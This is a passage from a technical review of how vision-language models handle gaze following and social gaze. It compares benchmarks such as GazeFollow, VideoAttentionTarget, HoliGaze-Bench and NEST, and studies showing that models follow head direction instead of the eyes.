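Wang, Gupta and colleagues tested four prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B. The first asks for the answer directly. The second asks the model to reason step by step, and the third suggests the steps: describe the scene, work out where the head and eyes point, list the targets within view and choose one. The fourth adds two worked examples with images. The table shows angular error on GazeFollow and F1 on the three social gaze relations in VideoAttentionTarget.

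| Prompt | Angular error | F1, looking at a head | F1, mutual gaze | F1, shared attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.5° | 0.699 | 0.794 | 0.630 |
| Free reasoning | 36.2° | 0.691 | 0.749 | 0.608 |
| Suggested steps | 33.5° | 0.695 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| Reasoning and two examples | 30.7° | 0.643 | 0.756 | 0.538 |

With the plain prompt, Qwen does no better than always pointing at the centre of the image (49°). Reasoning and examples cut the error by more than a third, so an untrained model's gaze score depends heavily on the prompt.

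The prompt's coordinate format may also matter. To check that Qwen understood the head boxes, the researchers asked it whether a given box contained a head. Its accuracy was 88% when coordinates ran from 0 to 1,000, the scale that Qwen3-VL uses, but 77% when they ran from 0 to 1, as they do in the example prompts for gaze. Most of the boxes that it wrongly said contained a head were close to a real one, so in a crowded scene it might follow the wrong person's gaze.

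None of this reasoning helped much on social gaze. Wang, Gupta and colleagues suggest that social gaze depends more on understanding the situation, which language models are already good at, than on geometry. The F1 scores can't confirm that, because F1 can also change just because a model answers "yes" more or less often. This could explain the drop from 0.630 to 0.538 on shared attention.

### What fine-tuning changes

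Fine-tuning on GazeFollow brought Qwen3-VL-8B from 30.7° to 14.5° on the full test set. More data kept helping:

| Training examples | Angular error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.4° |
| 10,000 | 20.5° |
| 50,000 | 16.0° |
| All, about 125,000 | 14.5° |

Model size mattered much less, with the 2-billion-parameter version reaching 16.1° and the 4-billion one 14.8°. The gains also carried over to other footage, as training on GazeFollow alone cut the 8-billion model's distance on VideoAttentionTarget from 0.249 to 0.130.

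The researchers froze the vision encoder and trained only small additions to the language model, so the encoder must already have been passing on much of the necessary information, which the language model hadn't learned to use. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the encoder. When Tang and colleagues froze the encoder of their own model, the model's average distance across five gaze benchmarks rose from 0.109 to 0.138.

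Part of the error also comes from variation among the model's answers. When the fine-tuned Qwen model answers the same question several times with some randomness, its points tend to cluster around a few plausible targets. Averaging 16 answers gives an error of 12.6°, against 15.1° for a single answer. Choosing the closest of the 16 gives 6.9°, but that is only an upper limit on performance, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

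### Is social gaze nearly solved?

On social gaze, fine-tuned language models come close to specialised ones and sometimes beat them. Even untrained open models score between 0.63 and 0.83 on VideoAttentionTarget, which looks respectable. These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

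Half of the pairs in EyeVLM's test set are positive, so a program that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67. Scores of 0.63 to 0.70 may therefore mean very little.

The study's blind baseline shows how little. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B the prompt and the head boxes without the image, and published its F1 together with the share of pairs for which it answered "yes". On a balanced set, those two numbers determine the rest. The correct "yes" answers, as a share of all pairs, are

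F1 × (share of "yes" answers + 0.5) / 2,

and precision, recall and accuracy follow from that. The last column of the table is average precision, which measures how well the model's probabilities rank real cases above false ones. Random ranking gives about 0.5.

| Relation | Image given? | F1 | Answers "yes" | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a head | yes | 0.70 | 55% | 67% | 73% | 68% | 0.66 |
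| Looking at a head | no | 0.66 | 90% | 51% | 93% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Mutual gaze | yes | 0.79 | 67% | 69% | 93% | 76% | 0.73 |
| Mutual gaze | no | 0.69 | 91% | 53% | 97% | 56% | 0.53 |
| Shared attention | yes | 0.63 | 69% | 54% | 75% | 56% | 0.54 |
| Shared attention | no | 0.53 | 59% | 49% | 58% | 49% | 0.49 |

When the model judges whether someone is looking at a head, the image adds only 0.04 to F1 but 16 points to accuracy, so the model does use it. The model does best on mutual gaze, though almost a third of its "yes" answers there are wrong. On shared attention it is barely better than chance, and its F1 is lower than always answering "yes" would give. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model with no visual training, has the same average precision on shared attention (0.537) as the model with the image.

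The text-only model's results also show how arbitrary F1 can be. It answered "yes" for only 1% of the pairs when asked about looking at a head and 6% when asked about mutual gaze, and its F1 scores were 0.03 and 0.05. The blind version of Qwen3-VL had hardly more skill but scored 0.66 and 0.69 on the same questions.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro score higher, from 0.72 to 0.88, but their share of "yes" answers isn't published. For an F1 above 0.67 on a balanced set, accuracy must lie between 2 − 1/F1 (if the model finds every real case) and 1/(2 − F1) (if all of its "yes" answers are right). The table gives F1 on 1,000 pairs per relation, with the possible accuracy range in brackets.

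| Model | Looking at a head | Mutual gaze | Shared attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 (70–81%) | 0.88 (86–89%) | 0.72 (61–78%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.80 (75–83%) | 0.85 (82–87%) | 0.73 (62–78%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.84 (80–86%) | 0.93 (93–94%) | 0.72 (62–78%) |
| MTGS | 0.85 (82–87%) | 0.90 (89–91%) | 0.82 (78–85%) |

The two proprietary models recognise mutual gaze with at least 82% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They are also well above chance at judging whether one person is looking at another. Shared attention remains hard for them, and their true accuracy there could be little more than 60%.

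On ChildPlay, the best fine-tuned Qwen model beats MTGS on all three relations, with an F1 on shared attention of 0.80 against 0.73. The comparison favours Qwen somewhat because its training pairs were balanced like the test set, whereas MTGS was trained on a larger set with many more negative pairs. ChildPlay's test set is also small, with 426 positive cases of mutual gaze (213 pairs of heads, each counted in both orders).

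Ordinary footage is probably harder than either test, because Wang, Gupta and colleagues left out small heads and moments close to the start or end of a gaze event, when someone may be halfway through looking away. Shared attention in these datasets covers only cases where both people look at a third person's head, so the results don't show whether a model can tell that two people are looking at the same cup.

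### Describing the target in words

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VL4Gaze*, turned GazeFollow's annotations into 489,000 questions on 124,000 images. Each question identifies the person by a description, such as "the man wearing a beige sweater", instead of a head box. There are four tasks:

- name the object that the person is looking at
- give the direction of the gaze, out of eight
- give the coordinates of the target, or report that it is outside the image
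- recognise that a description fits several people or nobody

The table compares two proprietary models with Qwen3-VL-8B before and after fine-tuning. The proprietary models answered a random 1,000-question subset of the test set, while Qwen answered the full set. All the models that were not fine-tuned had worked examples in the prompt.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
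|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object: word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 43.0 | 40.9 | 36.7 | 61.1 |
| Object: score from a judging model | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Direction: correct out of eight | 43.6% | 57.5% | 33.4% | 85.6% |
| Direction: angular error | 44.8° | 28.8° | 57.6° | 9.0° |
| Point: distance | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.281 | 0.067 |
| Ambiguous description: F1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

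Fine-tuning clearly improves direction and location, but the gain in naming objects is much less certain because Qwen3-VL-32B both wrote the reference descriptions and judged the answers. After the smaller Qwen model was trained on these descriptions, its word overlap with the references rose by 66% but its score from the judge rose by only 13%. Much of the improvement was therefore in matching the wording. The judge scored the fine-tuned model level with GPT-5, which had no such training.

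VL4Gaze's angular errors aren't comparable with EyeVLM's because VL4Gaze rounds every direction to the nearest of eight, 45° apart, so an answer can be off by up to 22° and still count as perfect. Random guessing gives an average error of 90°, and the untrained 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's error was about the same, at 88.5°.

The distances don't match either. Both studies fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on GazeFollow images, but one reports a distance of 0.110 and the other 0.067, which is well below the 0.096 that one person scores. This is most likely because VL4Gaze handles the ten marks for each target differently.

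### Newer models

In November 2026, Tang and colleagues published HoliGaze-Bench, with 8,000 questions on 6,143 images. They tested 33 models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Grok-4.6, though not Gemini 4. The same models answered in several formats, so the results show how much the format matters. Their model, LookAnything, has 2 billion parameters and was trained on the training portions of most of the same datasets.

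| Model | Point: distance | Box around the target: mean overlap | Choose the target's description (5 options) | Left or right, nearer or farther (4 options) | Eye contact with the camera (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.131 | 0.038 | 60.9% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.194 | 0.029 | 58.1% | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.176 | 0.116 | 51.0% | 57.3% | 82.4% |
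| Grok-4.6 | 0.241 | 0.076 | 50.5% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.223 | 0.152 | 15.9% | 36.5% | 81.1% |
| LookAnything | 0.094 | 0.333 | 76.4% | 86.3% | 84.7% |

Gemini-3.7-Flash predicts gaze points most accurately of the 33 models, with a third less error than Gemini-3.1-Pro. Its distance of 0.131 equals Gemini-3.1-Pro's in EyeVLM, but the two figures come from different images and prompts. In HoliGaze-Bench, the model must find the person from a description, without worked examples.

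On eye contact with the camera, Gemini-3.7-Flash, GPT-5.6-Sol and LookAnything score within three points of one another. The test seems to contain about 450 such questions, so the margin of error is larger than these differences. On the box task, LookAnything scores almost three times as high as GPT-5.6-Sol, a difference that someone who tested only eye contact would miss.

Some of the low scores probably come from the answer format. Gemini-3.7-Flash also scored only 0.047 when it had to draw boxes around the heads of everyone looking at a given object, but 0.717 when it could pick those people from a list of descriptions, so it could often identify who was looking. By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B drew better boxes around targets than any of the other 32 models, but chose the right description less often than random guessing would (20%).

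Tang and colleagues also trained a version of LookAnything on the questions without images, to test how well it could do from the text alone. It chose the right description 40.6% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing. But they gave it the images during the test, so this isn't a true blind baseline. Its accuracy could come from clues in the answer options or from the underlying model's existing ability to interpret images.

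### Choosing an answer format

Coordinates are the most demanding answer format and the hardest to get right by guessing, but accuracy also depends on the model's skill at writing coordinates. To separate that skill from reading gaze, Wang, Gupta and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B choose a cell in a grid instead. With 16 cells it was right 12.4% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance, and with 100 cells it did no better than chance. At every grid size, its answers were farther from the true gaze target than when it gave coordinates. This suggests that writing coordinates isn't the main obstacle, although naming a cell by letters for its row and column may be just as awkward. A better control is to ask for the coordinates of a named object in the same image. If the model can locate a cup but not what a woman is looking at, its difficulty is with reading gaze.

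Average distance also doesn't show whether the answers are useful, because a point just outside a small phone can score the same as one just inside a large television. When the dataset has boxes around the targets, the share of points that land inside the right box is more informative.

Object names are closest to what most users want and avoid the coordinate problem, but they are also the easiest to guess from the scene. Someone sitting at a laptop is usually looking at it, so a model can name the laptop without examining the person's face. The evaluator should include images where the person looks away from the obvious object, accept any wording that identifies the right thing, and use a judge that didn't write the reference answers.

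Yes/no questions are easy to score and suit social gaze, but they make a bias towards one answer hard to see. Evaluations should always report the share of "yes" answers, accuracy on a balanced set and a blind baseline alongside F1. Yes/no answers also don't show how the model reached them. Two people in conversation usually look at each other, so a model can be right about mutual gaze because it recognised a conversation.

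Asking for both a gaze point and a yes/no answer about the same person exposes some of these guesses. If the model says that A is looking at B but puts A's gaze point on the table, at least one of the answers wasn't based on A's gaze. The specialised models in EyeVLM can't contradict themselves this way about whether someone is looking at a head or whether two people are looking at each other, because the researchers computed those answers from the predicted gaze points.

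A gaze test should include some questions with no valid answer, such as those whose description fits two people, to check whether the model declines to answer. On such questions in HoliGaze-Bench, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 0.62 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.05. GPT-5.6-Sol usually answered anyway, which a test with only clear questions would not reveal.

Every score in this section comes from single images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaze World Model* that video benchmarks for gaze also score frame by frame. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can tell when someone's gaze moves from one target to another.

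## Why models follow the head instead of the eyes

People usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at, so in most photographs a model can find the target from the direction of the head. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model used the eyes. To show whether it did, a test must include photographs in which the head points at one object and the eyes at another.

### A first round with 111 models

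Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, began with a simpler test. They took 900 photographs of two actresses, each sitting alone at a table with two to four objects on it. The camera was in front of the actress or to one side, and the spacing between the objects varied. Each photograph had a multiple-choice question asking which object she was looking at. Random guessing would get 42% right.

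Of the 111 models, 94 did not do significantly better than guessing. Each model answered once per photograph, so a score of about 45% would have been significantly better than guessing. The best models got about half of the questions right, while 65 human participants averaged 91%.

Zhang and colleagues then asked five of the strongest models every question ten more times. These models did worse when the objects stood closer together, so they were not simply guessing. People did better on photographs taken from the front, where the eyes are easiest to see, but the camera's position made little difference to the models. This suggested that the models were using the direction of the head rather than the eyes.

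### Photographs that separate the head from the eyes

The second round tested this idea directly. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2026), the same team took 1,360 new photographs of one actor with two to four objects, under three conditions:

- Free head: the actor looked at an object and held his head however he liked.
- Matching head: he turned his head towards an object and looked at the same object.
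- Misleading head: he kept his head in that position and moved only his eyes to each of the other objects in turn.

A matching photograph and the misleading ones that follow it therefore differ almost only in the eyes. If a model gives the same answer for all of them, it isn't using the eyes.

The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each model answered a question about every photograph 16 times, worded differently each time, for a total of 21,760 answers per model. The table shows accuracy in the free-head condition. Moondream2 is a small language model with a built-in gaze function, and Gaze-LLE is the specialised gaze model from the previous section.

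| Who answered | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (first-round photographs) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2 | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 64% | 43% | 29% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62% | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

With four objects, GPT-5.2 scores six points above guessing and 45 points below people. It is the newest model in the study, dating from December 2025, but it does no better than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older.

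The human scores come from the first round, because Zhang and colleagues did not show the new photographs to people. GPT-4o scored about the same on both sets (58%, 43% and 33% in the first round), so the free-head comparison is probably fair. There is no human score for photographs with a misleading head.

### Four tests and the types they define

Zhang and colleagues used four tests to work out how each model combines the two cues.

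1. Does the model score well below people? Every model did.
2. Is it biased towards the head? The team looked for four signs and required at least three. The model picks the object that the head points at more often than the one the eyes are on. It gives the same answer when only the eyes have moved. It scores better with a matching head than with a misleading one. Its answers land farther from the true target as the head points farther away from it.
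3. Do the eyes have any effect? If the head stays still and the eyes move farther from the object it points at, the model's answers should move away from that object too.
4. If the eyes do have an effect, does the model switch between the two cues or blend them? A model that switches would choose the head's object less often as soon as the eyes left it, and the rate would then stay level. A model that reads the eyes only roughly would choose it less and less often as the eyes moved farther away.

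A "head-only" model fails the third test, so it largely ignores the eyes. A "head-dominant" model uses the eyes, but only coarsely. No model in the study fit the other three types, which are models that read gaze as well as people do, those that are less accurate than people but not strongly biased, and those that switch between the head and the eyes.

| Model | Picks the head's object more often than the eyes' object | Answers respond to the eyes | Type |
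|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | yes | no | head-only |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | yes | no | head-only |
| Gaze-LLE | yes | no | head-only |
| Moondream2 | yes | yes | head-dominant |
| GPT-4o | no | yes | head-dominant |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | no | yes | head-dominant |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | no | yes | unclear |

All seven models showed the other three signs of head bias, so that finding is solid. The sorting of models into types is less certain. GPT-5.2 was classed as head-only because, averaged over all spacings of the objects, the effect of the eyes on its answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). But its answers shifted slightly with the eyes when the objects were far apart (p = 0.028), and it did better on photographs taken from the front, as people do, so it may make some use of the eyes.

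### How much the head explains

GPT-5.2 answered 45% of the questions correctly when the head matched the eyes and 28% when the head was misleading. Guessing would score 33% and 30% respectively if there were equal numbers of scenes with two, three and four objects, and other plausible mixes change the guessing scores by only a point or two. The two guessing scores differ because scenes with more objects are harder to guess and supply a larger share of the misleading photographs. A scene with n objects has n head positions, each giving one matching photograph and n − 1 misleading ones, so a scene with four objects supplies 12 misleading photographs and a scene with two supplies only 2.

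A model that always followed the head would score 100% on the matching photographs and 0% on the misleading ones. GPT-5.2 scores 12 points above guessing on the matching photographs and 2 points below it on the misleading ones, so it follows the head only loosely. Gaze-LLE follows the head much more closely, scoring 63% and 16% on the photographs held back to test it.

When a group of photographs differed only in the eyes, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer to all of them 58% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance. That answer was the object the head pointed at in only half of those cases, and some other object in the rest. The evidence that GPT-5.2 neglects the eyes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it follows the head.

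The bias also doesn't explain the whole gap between models and people. Even when the head points at the answer, GPT-5.2 is wrong more than half the time. Removing the bias might raise its score on the misleading photographs to only about 45%.

### Explanations that Zhang and colleagues tested

| Possible cause | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The images are too small | People did well with images of 448×448 pixels. On 100 photographs, GPT-5.2 scored 39% at 448 pixels, 34% at 896 and 39% at 1,024 | Not the sole cause |
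| The model can't match names to objects | Another model put a named object in the wrong place 25 times in 8,000. Listing the objects from left to right in the prompt added 2 points for GPT-5.2 | Ruled out as a main cause |
| The model misunderstands the task | Telling models how to solve it made no significant difference, except 0.8 points for InternLM | Ruled out as a main cause |
| Software misreads the answers | GPT-5.2 always replied with a single letter | Ruled out for GPT-5.2 |
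| The model can't attend to something as small as an eye | Models were also inaccurate when the head, which is much larger, pointed at the answer | Not the sole cause |
| Cutting images into patches loses detail | Gaze-LLE has the same bias | Not the sole cause |
| The models are too small | Size explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy across 106 models, and release date less than 3% across 75 | Larger and newer models did no better |

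The resolution test is one of the weaker checks because it used only 100 photographs, and the margin of error at 1,024 pixels runs from 29% to 49%. The test rules out a large gain from sharper images, but not a gain of up to ten points.

The check on object names relies partly on Moondream3, whose results don't show that GPT-5.2 can locate the objects. The prompts that listed the objects in order are better evidence, because they raised scores by only 2 points, and a model that couldn't tell the objects apart should have gained more.

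The prompts used by Zhang and colleagues included the instruction "Please focus on the eyes" and a step-by-step version that told the model to find the face, then the eyes, then trace the line of sight. But every prompt also told the model that it did not need to report its reasoning. In tests by Wang, Gupta and colleagues, writing out its reasoning helped Qwen3-VL-8B follow gaze. The study by Zhang and colleagues therefore shows that models understood the question, but not how well they would do if they wrote out their reasoning.

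Gaze-LLE's encoder also cuts the image into patches, so the comparison doesn't rule out patches as a cause of the bias, and Zhang and colleagues say that they probably contribute. But the comparison shows that the bias can arise without a language model, so the way a language model compresses patches into tokens can't be the only cause.

### Training data and the Gaze-LLE experiment

Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is training data. Images with clear eye detail are rare in that data, and in most of them the head already points at the target. People also learn to read gaze by interacting with others, and internet images capture little of that experience. *Differential Contrastive Training for Gaze Estimation* (2025) similarly points out that CLIP was not trained on faces paired with standard descriptions of their gaze direction.

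To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gaze-LLE on their own photographs. They pooled all 2,260 from both rounds and randomly assigned 70% to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing. The table gives accuracy on the test photographs before and after fine-tuning, averaged over five training runs, with approximate guessing rates.

| Photographs | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
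| First round | 63.8% | 85.8% | 42% |
| Free head | 65.2% | 76.8% | 33% |
| Matching head | 62.8% | 70.0% | 33% |
| Misleading head | 15.7% | 34.2% | 30% |

Training more than doubled Gaze-LLE's accuracy on the misleading photographs. Before training, it scored 15.7%, about half of what guessing would, because it kept following the head to the wrong object. After training, it scored about four points more than guessing. The published percentages fit a test set of 147 misleading photographs, which gives a margin of error of about eight points either way. The improvement is therefore real, but the final score can't be told apart from guessing. Training mostly stopped the model from following the head, but didn't teach it to read the eyes reliably.

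The random split inflates even this result. The photographs show only three people, and the actor from the second round is in both the training and test sets. For many test photographs, the training set probably contained the same man at the same table with his head in the same position but his eyes on another object. Gaze-LLE reached 98% accuracy on its training photographs, so it had largely memorised them.

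The experiment also can't separate the effect of data from that of architecture, because it varied the data but used only one architecture. It shows that fine-tuning on photographs with misleading head directions can reduce the bias. A stronger test would train on some people and test on others. It would also fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same number of photographs without misleading head directions, to check that the misleading ones made the difference.

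### Evidence from other gaze models

A newer specialised model casts doubt on the idea that data matters more than architecture. *PaGE* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its model on the photographs by Zhang and colleagues without training on them. The largest version scored 72.0%, against 45.4% for Gaze-LLE. PaGE's labelled training data came from GazeFollow, VideoAttentionTarget and ChildPlay, which developers of earlier gaze models also used, so the labelled data is unlikely to explain the 27-point gain.

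PaGE uses a newer encoder than Gaze-LLE, DINOv3 instead of DINOv2, and fine-tunes it, whereas Gaze-LLE keeps its encoder frozen. It also processes an enlarged crop of the person's head alongside the whole scene, which spreads the eyes over more patches. In the Gaze-LLE paper's experiments, adding a head crop had helped little. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the method of combining the two images, which matched the top left of the head crop with the top left of the scene.

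Ye and colleagues measured the effect of each change on the older datasets. On VideoAttentionTarget, the new encoder alone slightly raised the average distance from the true target, from 0.108 to 0.112, and adding the head crop lowered it to 0.100. They didn't repeat these comparisons on the photographs by Zhang and colleagues, so the head crop is a likely but unproven cause of the gain there.

They also give only one overall score for those photographs. If it covers the 1,360 from the second round, the head is misleading in about half of them. A model that scored 72% would then need to get at least 45% of the misleading ones right, even if it made no mistakes on the others. That would be well above guessing, and above Gaze-LLE's score after fine-tuning.

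Another experiment in *PaGE* supports the data explanation. Ye and colleagues added 20,000 training images of people looking at computer screens, a task in which small eye movements matter. Before this training, the model tended to predict the centre of the screen. The training reduced its average distance from the target from 0.096 to 0.052 and hardly changed its scores on the older datasets. The three people in the test did not appear in the training images, so memorised faces can't explain the gain. The architecture can evidently learn finer cues when its training data requires them.

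The training method also matters. *Enhancing Gaze Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models for Gaze Following* compares three versions of a gaze model trained on the same images, using the one-third of GazeFollow's test images in which the person is not looking at the most obvious object. Gaze-LLE's average angular error on these test images was 21.1°, and fine-tuning the whole encoder lowered it only to 20.7°. Limiting the changes mainly to the region around the head, and penalising the model for evidence outside a 30° cone around the true direction, lowered it to 18.0°.

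### Whether the encoder sees the eyes

A multimodal model could misread gaze because its encoder drops the direction of the eyes or because its language model doesn't use what the encoder provides. A linear probe can help tell which. The probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity, such as an angle, from the encoder's output, while the encoder stays unchanged. If the probe can predict the direction of the eyes, the encoder's output contains that information.

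In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, Shkolnikov (2026) used probes to predict gaze direction from encoder outputs on 45,000 face images. The probe on DINOv3 had an average error of 3.1° and explained 79% of the variation. The probe on DINOv2, the encoder in Gaze-LLE, explained 21 percentage points less, which suggests that the choice of encoder also limits how well a gaze model can do.

Shkolnikov compared two ways of getting finger joint angles from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A probe on the model's internal features had an average error of 7.3°. The model's answers in text had an average error of 20.0°, even with examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 2,000 images cut the text error to 7.5° by teaching the model to express information it already had.

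The same may be true of gaze, which would fit the earlier finding that Qwen3-VL improves greatly with fine-tuning even when its encoder stays frozen. But Shkolnikov compared probes with text for hands, not for gaze. In addition, the gaze images are pictures of faces, in which the eyes are much larger than in a photograph of someone at a table. Since head and eyes usually point the same way, a probe can also do well partly by using the head's direction. Probing an encoder on photographs in which the head and eyes point in different directions would settle the question.

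### Working out what lies along the line of sight

After reading the direction of the eyes, the model must work out which object lies in that direction from where the person sits, and other studies suggest that models are weak at this too.

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, showed four OpenAI models images of a figure seen from above, in a room with letters or numbers on the floor. In early trials, the models struggled to tell which way the figure was facing, so the researchers added an arrow pointing that way. Even with the arrow, GPT-4o correctly named the symbol to the figure's left or right in 75% of cases when the figure faced roughly the same way as the viewer, but in only 2% when it faced the opposite way.

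*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in 103 models. Most models scored below chance when asked how a string of characters would look to someone on the opposite side. About three-quarters of their errors described the string as it appeared from the camera's position. The models did better when reasoning about another person's mind and rotating the characters were separate tasks, but failed when they had to do both at once.

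These tasks are harder than Zhang and colleagues' task, which doesn't require a model to imagine what the person sees. Confusing the person's left with the camera's left is also unlikely to explain their results, because it should cause the most errors in photographs taken from the front, and GPT-5.2 did better on those. A general weakness in spatial reasoning could still help explain why models often fail when the head points straight at the answer.

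### Good scores on internet photographs

Gaze-LLE and Moondream2 both match human accuracy on GazeFollow's internet photographs, but they are right 47% and 41% of the time when the target is one of four objects on a table. The two tests require different skills. In an everyday photograph, head direction, posture and the objects in the scene are often enough to find the target. On the table, any object could be the target, and the objects are so close together that head direction is too rough to tell them apart.

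Even high scores on internet photographs therefore can't show how well a model reads eyes. PaGE beats a single person on GazeFollow, with an average distance of 0.080 against 0.096, but gets more than a quarter of the table photographs wrong.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how often people's heads and eyes point in different directions. If this is uncommon in everyday life, a model that follows the head will usually be right. But they argue that people probably often glance at an object next to the one they face, because moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head. Larger mismatches are rarer but familiar enough that English has a phrase for them, "sidelong glance".

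The objection also doesn't apply to the free-head photographs, in which the actor moved naturally. People's first-round scores suggest they would have little trouble with these, but GPT-5.2 barely beat guessing when choosing among four objects. A device that has to tell which of several nearby things its user means would face the same problem, even if the user never looked at anything out of the corner of an eye.

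## Social signals that unfold over time in video

The actor in the table photographs held his gaze for each picture. In a conversation, a glance may last less than half a second, and its meaning depends on what other people are doing or saying. A listener who looks at the clock when the speaker invites questions may want to leave, but the same look means little if the speaker has just mentioned the time. A nod can mean "yes" after a question and "go on" in the middle of a story. Shared attention often involves a sequence, such as one person looking at a cup and another following their gaze to it.

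One frame is often not enough to recognise these cues. A frame from the middle of a nod shows a lowered head, which looks the same as the lowered head of someone reading notes. A frame from a glance shows where the eyes were, but not that they had just moved there or would soon move back.

### A glance in a half-hour talk

Suppose a listener glances at a colleague for 0.4 seconds during a 30-minute talk, and a user asks the model whom the listener looked at. If the model samples one frame per second, it has a 40% chance of capturing the glance. With 64 evenly spaced frames, about 28 seconds apart, the chance is 0.4 × 64/1,800, or about 1.4%.

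The model must then find that frame and read the eyes correctly. For illustration, the table uses a 70% chance that the model finds a sampled glance and, if it does, a 50% chance that it reads the glance correctly.

| Set-up | A frame shows the glance | The model finds it | The model reads it | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 uniform frames | 1.4% | 70% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1 frame per second | 40% | 70% | 50% | 14% |
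| 1 frame per second, perfect reading | 40% | 70% | 100% | 28% |
| 5 frames per second | 100% | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Fixing one step still leaves the model wrong most of the time. Sampling a 30-minute video at five frames per second also produces 9,000 frames, or 630,000 tokens at 70 per frame, and the model might find the glance less often in so much input.

A multiple-choice test would hide much of this. With four options per question and one frame per second, the model would see the glance in 14% of questions and guess correctly on about a quarter of the rest. It would score 36%, and most of its correct answers would be guesses.

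### Exchanges between children and caregivers

A model can often answer the social questions in Video-MME-v2 from tone of voice and context. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEST, a benchmark in which visible behaviour matters more. It has 14,024 questions on 1,208 clips of about 12 seconds, mostly of young children with adults. Annotators worked with the sound off, so every answer rests on something visible. The table gives accuracy on the clips from public sources.

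| Question | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is someone attending to? | 88.7% | 91.7% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Do two people share attention? | 93.2% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| What happens at a given time? | 95.3% | 67.3% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Does the other person react? | 79.3% | 62.4% | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| What caused the reaction? | 86.1% | 76.7% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
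| What did the action lead to? | 94.0% | 58.3% | 59.6% | 54.8% |

Qwen3.5-27B beats people at naming what someone is attending to but is 31 points behind them at judging shared attention. The model can often answer the first question by naming the toy in a child's hands, but to judge shared attention it has to relate two people to each other.

Models also identify causes more easily than consequences, while people find consequences easier. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a reaction narrows down what came before it, whereas an action could have many plausible results. But the clip shows the result, so a viewer doesn't need to predict it. The models' low scores on consequences suggest that they rely partly on what would normally happen.

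Models answer the questions about a given time more accurately when the action lasts longer. Median accuracy across models was about 44% for actions under a second and 60% for those of five seconds or more. The researchers think models do worse on short actions because fewer frames show them. That can explain the 16-point difference, but not why models still get 40% of the questions wrong when the action fills almost half of the clip.

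Specialised gaze models do little better on shared attention. Gaze-LLE scored 64.7%, less than three points above Qwen3.5-27B and far below people.

### Who looks at whom in a group

With several people in view, a model must also keep track of who is who. *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about gaze and gestures in videos of groups, including television dialogue and social deduction games. Its test set has about 1,000 questions in 16 categories. Some ask who is looking at whom, and others ask how one person's gaze responds to another's gesture.

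| Model | Gaze | Gesture | Gaze and gesture together | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.8% | 67.6% | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 60.4% | 39.0% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.2% | 46.5% | 37.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.8% | 59.0% | 40.8% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 56.6% | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rewarded for naming the right people | 48.0% | 64.4% | 45.6% | 52.6% |

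The labels limit what we can conclude from these scores. A gaze model produced the gaze labels, Gemini produced the gesture labels and wrote the questions, and people checked only a sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on gestures may partly reflect agreement with labels from its own model family. Kim and colleagues also report no human score in their main results, so it is unclear how close to 100% a careful viewer would come.

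The last row of the table comes from a training method that scores the people the model names in its reasoning. The extra reward is

precision × (1 + recall),

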